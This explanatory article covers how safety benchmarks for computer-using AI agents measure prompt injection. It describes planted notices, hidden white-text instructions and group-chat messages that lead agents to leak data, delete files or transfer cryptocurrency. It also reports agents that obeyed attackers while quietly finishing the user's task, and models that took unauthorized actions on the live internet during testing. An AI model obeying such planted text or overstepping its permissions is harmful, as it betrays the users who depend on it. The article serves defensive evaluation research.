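# Safety tests for computer-using agents and what a zero attack-success rate means

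## What are computer-using agents, and how are they attacked?

A computer-using agent is an AI model that follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to book a flight or reformat a spreadsheet, by reading a screen or web page and then clicking, typing or running commands. Early agents were poor at this. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best model completed 12.24% of 369 tasks on a real desktop system, compared with about 72% for people. Agents have since improved enough that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI offer them to the public, and users give them access to mailboxes, shopping accounts and company systems. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can try to exploit that access.

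An employee might tell an agent to request three days of leave on the company's staff website. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) includes a test task of this kind on a mock HR site, where the agent opens the right tab, fills in a form and submits it in four or five actions. An attacker could plant a false notice beside the form with an instruction to enter a staff number in the comments field, where an outsider could later collect it. Safety tests measure behavior such as whether the agent enters the number even though the employee never asked it to.

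### The agent's loop

The model operates the computer only through a separate program. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a loop in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the program sends the result back to the model.

For the leave request, the first screenshot shows the site's home page, and the model outputs an instruction to click the time-off tab. The program clicks the tab and sends back a new screenshot. This one shows an empty form, so the model outputs an instruction to type the dates. It may also output several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot. The loop ends when the model replies without another action or when it reaches a limit set by the developer. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, unless the agent had already marked the task as finished or impossible.

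Some agents work from text as well as pictures. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* can give the model a page's accessibility tree, a structured description like those used by screen readers for blind people. Each link, button and text box has its own line and reference number, so the model can click a button by its number without finding it in an image. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other inputs, including screenshots with numbered boxes drawn over the clickable parts, captions that a second model writes for the page's images, and the page's raw code. These differences matter for testing because an attack can reach an agent only through something the agent reads.

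Liu and colleagues write one turn of the loop as a function:

$$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, H_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at that step, $p_u$ is the user's instruction, $p_s$ is the developer's standing instructions, and $H_t$ is the record of earlier actions, which only some agents receive. The false notice changes only $o_t$. The employee's request and the model stay the same, but the agent's next action can still change. That action leads to a new page, which may hold more of the attacker's content, so one bad step can lead to others.

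Agents are vulnerable because all of these inputs reach the model together. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) traces the problem to the agent's history, which mixes the user's words with text from web pages, and to the agent's lack of a reliable way to treat only the user's words as instructions. A person filling in the form would know not to take orders from a banner on a website. The model has to infer this from the text, and Anthropic warns developers that its models sometimes get it wrong.

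### Prompt injection and its channels

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in content an agent reads, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, except that it tries to trick the AI system working for a person rather than the person. Researchers use the terminology somewhat inconsistently. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) calls an injection "direct" when the harmful text is in the user's own prompt and "indirect" when it is in the agent's surroundings. The false notice is an indirect injection, which is what "prompt injection" usually means when the term is applied to agents that browse.

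The planted content can reach the agent through several channels.

| Channel | What it consists of | On the staff website |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Posts, banners and help notes that people can also read | A false policy notice beside the form |
| Hidden text | Text that people do not see but the agent may process | The same notice, invisible to the employee |
| Pop-ups | Boxes that open over the page, sometimes midway through the task | A box that covers the half-finished form |
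| Images | Pictures whose content or fine detail influences the model | A doctored picture on the home page |
| Altered page elements | Labels, buttons or preset values that someone has changed | A "reason for leave" label that now asks for a staff number |

Attackers can hide instructions to an agent in text that the user cannot see. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains an instruction, in white text, to forward confidential messages to an outside address.

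Tests differ in which channels they cover. Saban's main experiments use five: visible text, hidden text, pop-ups, altered elements and help notes next to a form. A separate set of only 50 episodes covers attacks that arrive through what the agent sees in the screenshot. An episode is one run of one agent on one task.

Tests also differ in how much power they give the attacker. Liu and colleagues distinguish an attacker who owns the website, or has broken into it, from one who only has an account there. The first can rewrite the leave form, while the second can only post where the site accepts posts. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) allow only the weaker attacker, who may add text to forum comments, chat messages and shared files, and they criticise earlier studies for assuming full control of the page. An agent that withstands an attacker who can rewrite the form is more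 reassuring than one that withstands an attacker who can only post. But a high success rate for an attacker who controls the whole site may overstate the danger on sites that control access well.

### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage because of planted content, but also because its user has bad intentions. For example, an employee could ask the agent to forge a medical certificate and attach it to the leave request. Nobody has deceived the agent about what its user wants. A safe agent has to refuse its user here, whereas with the false notice it should ignore the notice and keep helping the user.

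An ordinary instruction can also cause harm in some contexts. Suppose the employee asks the agent to attach the supporting document from a shared folder, and the document also contains a colleague's password. The agent leaks the password even though the request was harmless and nobody planted an instruction. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines this kind of failure as an unsafe action that goes against the user's intent and arises naturally from harmless features of the instruction or the setting.

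These need to be kept apart because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and put misuse by the user, injection through the environment, and harm from benign goals in separate categories. They then ran twelve models on four benchmarks that covered misuse, injection and cases where an agent pursues its goal past the limits the user would expect. The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed little, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The comparison is small, but it does not support the idea of a single "agent safety" score.

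*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on ordinary instructions. Each of its 300 tasks starts from a harmless request, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, caused harm in 73.0% of them. When the researchers reworded the requests to make the malicious purpose explicit, the rate dropped substantially, which suggests that the model's caution depends heavily on wording. The categories overlap, though, because 50 of the 300 tasks involve pop-ups with misleading instructions, which is prompt injection by any usual definition. Without those tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate is about 69%.

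Saban makes the same distinction when he compares his own, far lower result with that study's. In his tests the page tries to override a harmless instruction, whereas in most of Ding and colleagues' tasks, carrying out the instruction causes the harm. An agent that sticks firmly to its instructions would therefore do well on Saban's test but could still do badly on theirs.

### Two meanings of "multi-step"

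Many published results carry the label "multi-step", and it can describe either the user's task or the attack.

A multi-step task needs several actions in order. The leave request is an example, even if the attack is a single false notice that appears once. In Saban's headline figure, "multi-step" likewise refers to the length of the task, which is roughly 4 to 12 actions. One of Saban's eight families of attack is also called "multi-step", but the headline figure pools all eight. The harness, the software that sets up the site and runs the agent, could show the planted content at the start of a task or partway through.

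A multi-step attack is split across several steps, each of which may look harmless alone. On the staff website, the parts could sit on three different pages, none of which contains an odd request. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 test cases of this kind, each pairing a harmful objective with a series of steps that look legitimate individually. The coding agent Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-Coder, carried out the harm in 73.63% of cases. A check that evaluates each action separately can approve them all and miss the harm they cause together.

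*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms of attack on agents that call software tools rather than operate a screen. GPT-5.1 carried out the attacker's task in 2.08% of cases when the attack was a single planted message, and in 21.5% when it unfolded over several turns. The rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% for Gemini 3. Spreading out the attack may not account for the whole rise, because the longer attacks also adjusted to the agent's responses.

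The "multi-step" in a published attack-success rate may therefore refer only to the length of the user's task, not to attacks that arrive in pieces.

### Attack success rate

Nearly all of these studies report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked episodes or scenarios in which the attacker achieves their goal under a stated scoring rule. A scenario is a fixed pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and testers may run each one many times. If an agent handles the leave request 50 times with a false notice on the page and types the staff number into the comments field in four of those runs, the ASR is 4/50, or 8%. Runs without a notice don't count.

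The same attack success rate can mean different things in different studies, so the scoring rule matters as much as the percentage. Jiang and colleagues count a success only when the agent fully achieves the malicious objective. Feng and colleagues have a second AI model read the record of each run and decide whether it was harmful. Ding and colleagues report an "attack success rate" even for tasks with no attacker, where an ordinary request leads to a bad outcome.

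Even a low attack-success rate can leave an agent at risk. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate for one of its browser agents "still represents meaningful risk". If an agent met a hundred such attacks, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 63%.

Published attack-success rates range from 0% to 100%. For six attacks on web agents that Liu and colleagues catalogued, the highest reported rates run from 67% to 100%. Liao and colleagues found that attacks on Claude 4.6 Opus, the strongest agent they tested, succeeded in 50% of cases when it had to carry out the whole task from the beginning. Some 2026 tests report no successes. Saban counted zero in 140 multi-step episodes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the success rate against Claude 4.5 was 0.0% for both the single message and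 the longer attack. If the employee's agent is one of these, what can the employee infer from the zero about the next false notice on the staff website?

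## How is a safety benchmark for these agents built?

What a zero attack-success rate (ASR) means depends partly on the test that produced it. Researchers building a benchmark for computer-using agents must choose an attacker, a computer that the agent can safely damage, a set of user tasks and attacker goals, and a rule for scoring each run. If a team turned the false notice on the staff website into such a benchmark, most of the choices it made before running any agent would raise or lower the ASR.

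### The attacker and the environment

The team first decides who the attacker is and what that person can change. The attacker in RedTeamCUA can only post text, and cannot change the user's request, the agent's standing instructions or the model itself. WASP, an earlier test that covers only websites, sets similar limits. But RedTeamCUA also helps the attacker by assuming that the planted text always relates to what the user is trying to do. On the staff website, this would mean a notice about leave on the page where the employee requests leave. An attacker who didn't know the user's task would often post something unrelated to it, so the resulting ASR describes only attacks that match the task.

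The team then needs a computer for the agent to use. A real staff website is a poor choice because an agent that obeyed the notice would leak a real number, and the site might change between runs. Many researchers instead build on two environments originally designed to measure ability rather than safety.

In OSWorld, Xie and colleagues run each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A configuration file names a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the machine's complete state, and lists the files to download and the programs to open before the agent starts. Many tasks begin with work already in progress, since people often want help partway through a job. When the agent stops, a script written for that task retrieves the relevant file, setting or browser cookie and checks it. The tasks use 134 different checking functions in total. An agent can damage the virtual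 machine without harming the host computer, but its browser can still reach the live internet.

The other environment, WebArena, has no such opening. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working imitations of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a platform for sharing code and a system for managing a shop's content. They filled the sites with data sampled from real ones and packaged them in Docker containers, which are isolated bundles of software that behave the same way on any machine. A script returns every site to the same starting state. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because anti-bot checks and changing content would have made it hard to compare agents fairly. They wrote 241 task templates and filled in the details to get 812 tasks.

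Test results also depend on how the agent operates the computer. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave models the same 52 malicious requests through a command line and through a graphical screen. GPT-5 completed 42% of them by typing commands but only 21% by using the screen, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 65% to 17%. The requests tested misuse by the user rather than prompt injection, but an agent that obeys a planted instruction has to work through the same interface. With the screen, agents often opened the wrong program and got stuck, so the lower rates partly reflect clumsiness.

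### The tasks and the planted text

Researchers learn little about an agent's safety from a task it cannot do. *OSGuard* (2026) therefore starts from 40 OSWorld tasks that the agent can already complete. Its 45 risky versions keep the user's instruction word for word and change only the environment, so if the agent does something unsafe, researchers can rule out basic inability as the reason.

Good tasks are expensive. Ding and colleagues had two people independently review each of their 300 tasks, and the reviewers initially agreed on 93.67% of them. The whole benchmark took more than 1,000 hours of expert work. A cheaper way to get a large number of cases is to write a few user tasks and a few attacker goals and combine them. Liao and colleagues paired 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals, then made four versions of each pair:

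$$9 \times 24 \times 4 = 864$$

Each of the four versions pairs a vague or detailed user request with an attack written in ordinary language or in code.

The wording of the user's request clearly affected how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of cases when the request was vague and 38.5% when it was detailed. When Liao and colleagues asked the agent only to look up information and report back, no attack succeeded. A team that tested only look-up requests could therefore report a zero attack-success rate for an agent that attackers can defeat more than a third of the time when users ask it to act.

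The team also has to decide where the planted text goes. *INFUSE* (2026) specifies each attack by its template, the kinds of content that can carry it, its position relative to the existing text, and a sign of success that a program can verify, such as a network request to the attacker's address. Keeping these separate lets researchers tell whether an attack worked because of its content or its location. In RedTeamCUA, a script inserts the text into the website's database, so every agent faces the same attack in the same place.

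### Running and scoring an episode

Before each run, the harness restores the environment. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older business software, uses a fresh Windows virtual machine every time. The harness records the relevant files and settings before and after the run, checks them, and discards the changes. Without a reset, a staff number that one agent typed into a comments field might still be there when the next agent started.

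Each run also needs a step or time limit. Xie and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both allowed 15 steps, while LegacyWorld allows 900 seconds. A tight limit can lower the ASR, because an agent may run out of steps before it finishes the attacker's goal. It can also make the agent seem less capable. Liao and colleagues confirmed that their agents could do the harmless tasks within 10 steps without an attack. Under attack, however, OpenAI's Operator completed only 76.8% of the users' tasks, partly because it spent steps on the attacker's goal and its own safety checks.

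The team can score the run with a script that inspects the computer's final state, or with a second AI model that reads the record of what the agent did. On the staff website, a script could look for the staff number in the submitted form. A script works well when the goal has one obvious result, but less well when an agent could cause the same harm in several ways.

Finally, the team removes the notice and runs the same tasks again to measure benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. An agent that refuses every leave request has an ASR of zero but doesn't help the employee. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measure only safety, so they cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) also reports utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still does what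 the user wanted.

Tian and colleagues also used harmless tasks as a control, but they made them by rewriting their malicious requests to remove the harmful intent while keeping the same structure and difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of the rewritten requests, and its completion rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. Most of its failures on the malicious requests had therefore come from refusal rather than inability.

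### RedTeamCUA and the agent's starting point

Liao and colleagues connected an OSWorld virtual machine to three self-hosted websites: a forum from WebArena, and a chat service and a file-sharing service from another benchmark, TheAgentCompany. This lets them study attacks that start on a website and do damage on the desktop. For example, a user might ask the agent to find installation advice on the forum and follow it. The nine user tasks involve installing software, changing settings and setting up projects. Of the 24 attacker goals, 5 are to leak files, 14 are to delete, alter or lock them, and 5 are to slow the computer down or disable its services. Scripts check whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

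In the main experiment, the harness first carries out a prepared series of actions that opens the page with the planted text. The agent then takes over and has 10 steps. Liao and colleagues did this because GPT-4o often failed to find the page in early trials, and those runs could not show whether it would resist the attack. They ran each example three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. Under these rules, the ASR was 7.6% for Operator, 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.2% for GPT-4o, the highest rate.

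Operator's low attack-success rate also depends on an attentive user. Operator asks for confirmation before critical actions and pauses when it detects a possible injection, and the researchers counted an attack as a failure if either check interrupted it. When they let Operator continue as though the user had approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%.

Liao and colleagues later reported higher figures, 83% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 50% for Claude 4.6 Opus, from a different experiment. In that experiment, the agents started at the beginning of the task and had 50 steps. The researchers used only the 50 tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often in the main experiment. Because the starting point, the step limit and the tasks all changed, 42.9% and 83% do not show a trend. The 50% for Claude 4.6 Opus also applies to this unusually dangerous set of tasks, not to the benchmark as a whole.

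Some agents attempted the same 50 tasks from both starting points, which gives a fairer comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR was 100% when it started at the planted text and 50% when it started from the beginning. Operator's ASR fell from 46% to 10% with its checks on, and from 94% to 42% with them off. Liao and colleagues attribute most of the difference between starting points to the agents' limited ability. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page in 15 of its 50 full-length runs. The number of tries may also have contributed, because the main experiment counted the attacker's best result from three tries, while the breakdown of the full-length runs gives only one outcome per task.

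The employee is more interested in the full-length result, since a real agent has to find its own way to the leave form. But that result can make a weak agent look safer than it is, because an attack counts as failed if the agent gets lost before reaching the planted text. This problem shrinks as agents improve. Claude 4.6 Opus reached the planted text in all 50 tasks, and the 25 attacks that failed did so because it recognised them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent from the Qwen team and XLANG Lab that completes 86.2% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, compared with 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on agents this capable will seldom fail because the agent got lost.

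In full-length runs, whenever an attack on Operator or Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded, the agent also finished the user's task. An employee whose agent had been attacked would see an approved leave request and have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

Other researchers have since reused the benchmark, which makes it easy to lose track of where the agents started. *When Actions Go Off-Task* specifies that it uses the 50 high-risk tasks. *Qwen-CUA* reports RedTeamCUA attack-success rates of 16.4% for the new agent and 36.6% for an earlier model, Qwen3.7. The lower rate is an improvement, but these figures are comparable with the 42.9% or the 50% only if the agents started from the same point and attempted the same tasks.

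### OS-Harm and the choice of scorer

RedTeamCUA covers only prompt injection. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 tasks that also cover deliberate misuse by the user and misbehavior by the model. The tasks run on OSWorld and use ordinary programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The harms include harassment, copyright infringement, disinformation and data theft.

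Kuntz and colleagues tested models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them tended to comply with many of the malicious requests, and they occasionally took unsafe actions without prompting by a user or attacker. They were also "relatively vulnerable" to static attacks, which the tester writes in advance and does not change in response to the agent. Because the benchmark divides its 150 tasks among three kinds of harm, it has far fewer prompt injection tasks than RedTeamCUA.

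An AI judge scores the OS-Harm runs. Its agreement with human reviewers, measured by the F1 score, was 0.76 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.79 for whether it behaved safely. F1 combines the share of true cases that the judge identifies with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, and a perfect judge would score 1. Liao and colleagues object that planted text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too, so they prefer to measure the attack-success rate with scripts. They also note that OS-Harm inherits OSWorld's open browser, so an attack could do real damage on the web during a test.

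Even a careful judge can miss harm if the evidence it examines doesn't show it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested this on OS-Harm episodes that people had already labelled. One AI judge read the record of the agent's actions, and another inspected the computer afterwards without seeing the record. On the 61 harmful episodes where both reached a verdict, the first judge caught 41, the second caught 39, and together they caught 47. In most of the harmful episodes that only the record revealed, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged.

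People labelled these episodes from the records, which probably favored the judge that also read the records. In a separate set of browser tests, where agents stole or altered stored data such as payment cards, reading the record caught 5 of 22 harms, while inspecting the browser and website caught 21. Setia and colleagues recommend running both judges and counting an episode as harmful if either one flags it. This also combines their false alarms, and on 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes the record-reading judge raised 6 and the computer-inspecting judge raised 14. But a benchmark with only one kind of scorer can report a lower ASR because it missed some successful attacks.

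### LivePI and the case for realism

Virtual machines and imitation websites leave out much of what surrounds a working agent, such as real accounts, saved conversations and messages from strangers. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) includes these. It runs OpenClaw, an agent that uses a browser, a command line, email and other tools, on an internet-connected server with test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited sum.

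Attacks arrive through seven surfaces: the three chat services, email, local documents, code repositories and public web posts. The attacker has five possible goals, which include forwarding a summary of private emails, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. Zhao and colleagues combined these surfaces and goals with twelve styles of attack wherever feasible, which gave 169 cases. An AI judge decides whether each attack succeeded, and the researchers check for concrete effects such as a sent email or a completed transaction. An attack counts as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

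Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest total attack success rate, at 10.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 29.6%. Success rates also varied widely between surfaces. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model, whereas none of the 50 web-post attacks succeeded against four of the five.

The group-chat result is the best argument for this kind of test. Zhao and colleagues traced it to OpenClaw's software, which passes group members' messages to the model in the same role as the user's messages, so any model would struggle to tell them apart. A simulated chat service could easily have missed this fault because it comes from how the real product handles real messages.

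The total also depends on how many cases each surface contributes. Email, local documents and web posts supply 150 of the 169 cases, and attacks through them succeeded less often. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. If Zhao and colleagues had weighted group chat, email, documents, repositories and web posts equally, the model's ASR would have been about 30% instead of 10.7%. Neither number applies to all users, because the risk depends on how often someone adds the agent to group chats. The repository figure is also uncertain because it is based on four cases.

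| | RedTeamCUA | OS-Harm | LivePI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by | Liao and colleagues | Kuntz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cases | 864 | 150 | 169 |
| Harms | Prompt injection | Misuse, prompt injection, model misbehavior | Prompt injection |
| Environment | Virtual desktop with three self-hosted websites | Virtual desktop with an open browser | Internet-connected server with test accounts |
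| Main scorer | Scripts | AI judge | AI judge and checks on real effects |
| ASR for prompt injection | 7.6–66.2% from the planted text; 10–83% on 50 high-risk tasks from the beginning | "Relatively vulnerable" | 10.7–29.6% |

Realistic tests also carry risks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on models that took unauthorized actions on the live internet during testing, after an outside company's environment had been misconfigured or deliberately connected. Zhao and colleagues limited the possible damage by controlling the accounts and the money in the wallet. Most researchers isolate their tests more than this. Li and colleagues classify 34 of their 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that agents use real or imitation tools in a closed setting, and only five as using containers with real tools or live systems.

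According to Li and colleagues, rates of unsafe behavior are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones covering similar risks. If so, a low rate in a simple sandbox may understate the risk. The evidence is indirect, because benchmarks that differ in realism usually also differ in their tasks, tools and scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception to the pattern, with an ASR of 10.7% on LivePI's live accounts and 50% on RedTeamCUA's imitation websites. But this comparison is very weak evidence about realism, because RedTeamCUA's 50 tasks were hand-picked for danger and most of LivePI's cases use its safer surfaces.

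### Many goals or many repeats

A team that can do 300 runs could try 300 attacks once each or 100 attacks three times each. Zhao and colleagues chose a wider variety of attacks and recorded one run per case. Liao and colleagues repeated each example three times, and their results show how much an agent's behavior can vary between runs.

Let $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ be the shares of examples in which at least one, at least two and all three runs succeeded. An example with two successes counts towards both $A_1$ and $A_2$, so adding the three shares gives the average number of successes per example. Dividing by three gives the average success rate of a single run:

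$$\text{ASR per run} = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + A_3}{3}$$

Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 42.9% of the examples worked at least once in three tries, 32.5% at least twice, and 21.6% all three times, an average success rate of about 32% per run. For Operator the shares were 7.6%, 1.1% and 0.1%, or about 3% per run. Roughly six in seven of the examples that ever worked against Operator worked only once. A team that ran each example once would have missed most of them and might have concluded that those attacks were harmless.

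Repeating tests does not make up for a narrow choice of goals, though. Attacks that tried to damage or lock files succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 52% to 60% of cases, depending on the website. Attacks that tried to leak files succeeded in 27% of cases through the chat service and never through the forum or the file-sharing site. Because 14 of the 24 goals involve damaging files, they count most towards the overall success rate of 42.9%. Giving leaks, file damage and disruption equal weight would lower it to about 35%. If Liao and colleagues had tested only leaks through the forum, they would have recorded no successes, even though 52% of file-damage attacks through the same forum succeeded.

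## What counts as a successful attack?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of runs. Researchers decide which outcomes count as successes and which runs to include, so two teams could watch the same agent handle the same 200 leave requests and report rates of 3% and 15% without either making a mistake.

### Three basic rates

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined three rates that later studies of prompt injection have reused. AgentDojo tests agents that call software tools, such as functions for sending an email or paying a bill, rather than agents that operate a screen. It pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to produce 629 scenarios, called security cases.

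$$\text{Benign utility} = \frac{\text{user tasks the agent solves with no attack}}{\text{all user tasks}}$$

$$\text{Utility under attack} = \frac{\text{security cases where the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects}}{\text{all security cases}}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{security cases where the agent achieves the attacker's goal}}{\text{all security cases}}$$

Debenedetti and colleagues also use the untargeted attack success rate, which is one minus utility under attack. It counts any attack that spoils the user's task, such as a false notice that confuses the agent into abandoning the leave request. The ordinary ASR excludes such cases because the attacker didn't get the staff number.

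Utility under attack and ASR need not add up to 100%. If the agent stops work as soon as it sees the notice, the episode counts toward neither. Some researchers drop the condition about side effects, and then a single episode can count toward both. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a utility under attack of 50.0% and an ASR of 57.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defense. These add up to 107.7%, so the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 7.7% of cases.

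### Starting an attack and finishing it

On the staff website, an agent might ignore the false notice, warn the employee about it, click on the comments field, type the staff number without submitting the form, or submit the form. The attacker gets the number only if the agent submits the form. But an agent that has typed the number has started to obey the notice, and a test that counts only submitted forms would score it the same as an agent that ignored the notice.

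*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured both stages on imitations of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and the forum Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user who can post comments or open issues but cannot change the page layout or other people's posts. The 21 attacker goals include deleting a project, changing the email address on an account and sending a phishing message. Each goal is paired with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on a post, which makes 42 scenarios. Each scenario is tested with two styles of attack, and every rate in the study is a share of the resulting 84 cases.

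To measure what they call intermediate success, Evtimov and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and decide whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. For end-to-end success, a rule written for each goal checked the final state of the website, for example whether the project still existed. They tested 13 combinations of model, software and defense. Attacks diverted the agent in 16.7% to 85.7% of cases, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 16.7%. Four of the combinations show how differently the two rates can behave:

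| Agent | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, calling browser tools | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its standing instructions | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both have an end-to-end ASR of zero here, but attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in 45 of the 84 cases and GPT-4o in only 14. GPT-4o also finished far more of the users' tasks. The end-to-end rate doesn't show these differences, which would matter to anyone choosing between the two models.

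Evtimov and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two stages to agents that obeyed the attacker but weren't capable enough to finish the task. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since an AI judge scored one stage and fixed rules scored the other. An agent can also count as diverted without working for the attacker. When the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for the 21 goals, its first action served the attacker in nearly half the cases. In some of those cases it later returned to the user's task, and in others it clicked on things that helped neither the attacker nor the user.

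This distinction is easily lost when others cite the result. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's "attack success rates" as 16% to 86% without mentioning that these are the rates for diversion. A reader would reasonably assume that up to 86% of attacks achieved their goal, which is about five times the true maximum.

Both attempted and completed attacks are worth reporting. Completed attacks do the damage, so they matter most to someone using the agent today. Attempts are a better guide to whether the model can tell the user's instructions from the attacker's, and a more skilled model with the same weakness would complete more of the attacks it attempts. Liao and colleagues report an attempt rate alongside the ASR for RedTeamCUA and use a separate scorer for each.

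Other researchers set the threshold for success between an attempted and a completed attack. In Cui, Wang and colleagues' *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), where false alerts appear in what the agent sees, an attack on a web, desktop or phone task succeeds if the agent chooses to click inside the attacker's button, whether or not the click has any effect. If the agent decides to obey but aims slightly to one side, the attack counts as a failure. Cui and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the semantic compromise rate, which counts runs where the agent accepts the attacker's aim or abandons the user's task. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, the attack success rate was 42.6% and the semantic compromise rate was 78.9%. However, the semantic compromise rate also includes runs where the agent's output merely broke the required format.

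*Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a similar choice on AgentDojo. Under the benchmark's strict rule, an attack fails if the agent tries to make the attacker's transfer but sends the money to the wrong account. A relaxed rule counts the attempt as a success.

A single rate also doesn't show what stopped an attack. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, therefore sorts runs into four outcomes: the model refuses, it delivers only part of the malicious content, a safeguard blocks its action, or the attack gets through. If a safeguard blocked every attack, the low rate would not hold in a product without that safeguard. Han also found that partial outcomes can be serious. When the user's task required the malicious tool, far fewer attacks fully succeeded, but 76.1% of runs still leaked data locally.

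Partial compliance is harder to score consistently than full success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two scoring methods to the same 14,560 runs. The methods gave similar counts of full successes (819 and 772) but very different counts of partial compliance (298 and 1,060). The similar totals for full success don't show that the methods agreed on individual runs, since each could have flagged different ones.

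### Which runs to divide by

Suppose a team writes 50 scenarios for the staff website and runs each four times, for a total of 200 attacked episodes. The agent starts on the attacker's goal in 30 episodes and completes it in 6. All 6 come from just 3 scenarios.

| What the team counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the agent starts on the attacker's goal | 30/200 | 15% |
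| Episodes in which the agent completes it | 6/200 | 3% |
| Scenarios in which the agent completes it at least once | 3/50 | 6% |

The team could fairly publish any of these figures, as long as it said which one it was. The 15% is the attempt rate. The 3% is the chance that a single run of a randomly chosen scenario ends in a completed attack, and the 6% is the share of scenarios in which an attacker with four tries succeeds at least once. None of these figures shows that the completed attacks were concentrated in 3 scenarios. The agent completed the attack in 6 of the 12 runs of those scenarios, so an employee who often needed one of those tasks would face a risk nearer 50%.

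If the agent had never completed the attack, readers couldn't tell from the success rate which denominator was used, because 0/200 and 0/50 are both 0%. The attempt rate could still be 15%.

Some researchers leave out runs in which the agent's output made no sense. *InjecAgent* (2024), another test of agents that call tools, reports one ASR over all cases and one over valid outputs only. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024) counts only valid outputs and treats an output as invalid if, for example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. If 50 of the 200 episodes on the staff website were invalid and none of those was a success, the completed rate would rise from 3% to 4%. The valid-only rate better describes how the agent behaves when it is working properly, but it is a poorer measure of what happens to users because they get the invalid runs too.

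Researchers can also leave out runs in which the agent never saw the attack. This would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR in the full-length runs on RedTeamCUA from 50% (25 of 50) to 71% (25 of 35), because in 15 runs the agent never found the right page.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports an ASR based only on cases where the agent completed the user's task. This excludes cases where the agent broke down altogether, but it can leave very few cases. In one category, Claude Code running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 had an ASR of 100% from only three cases.

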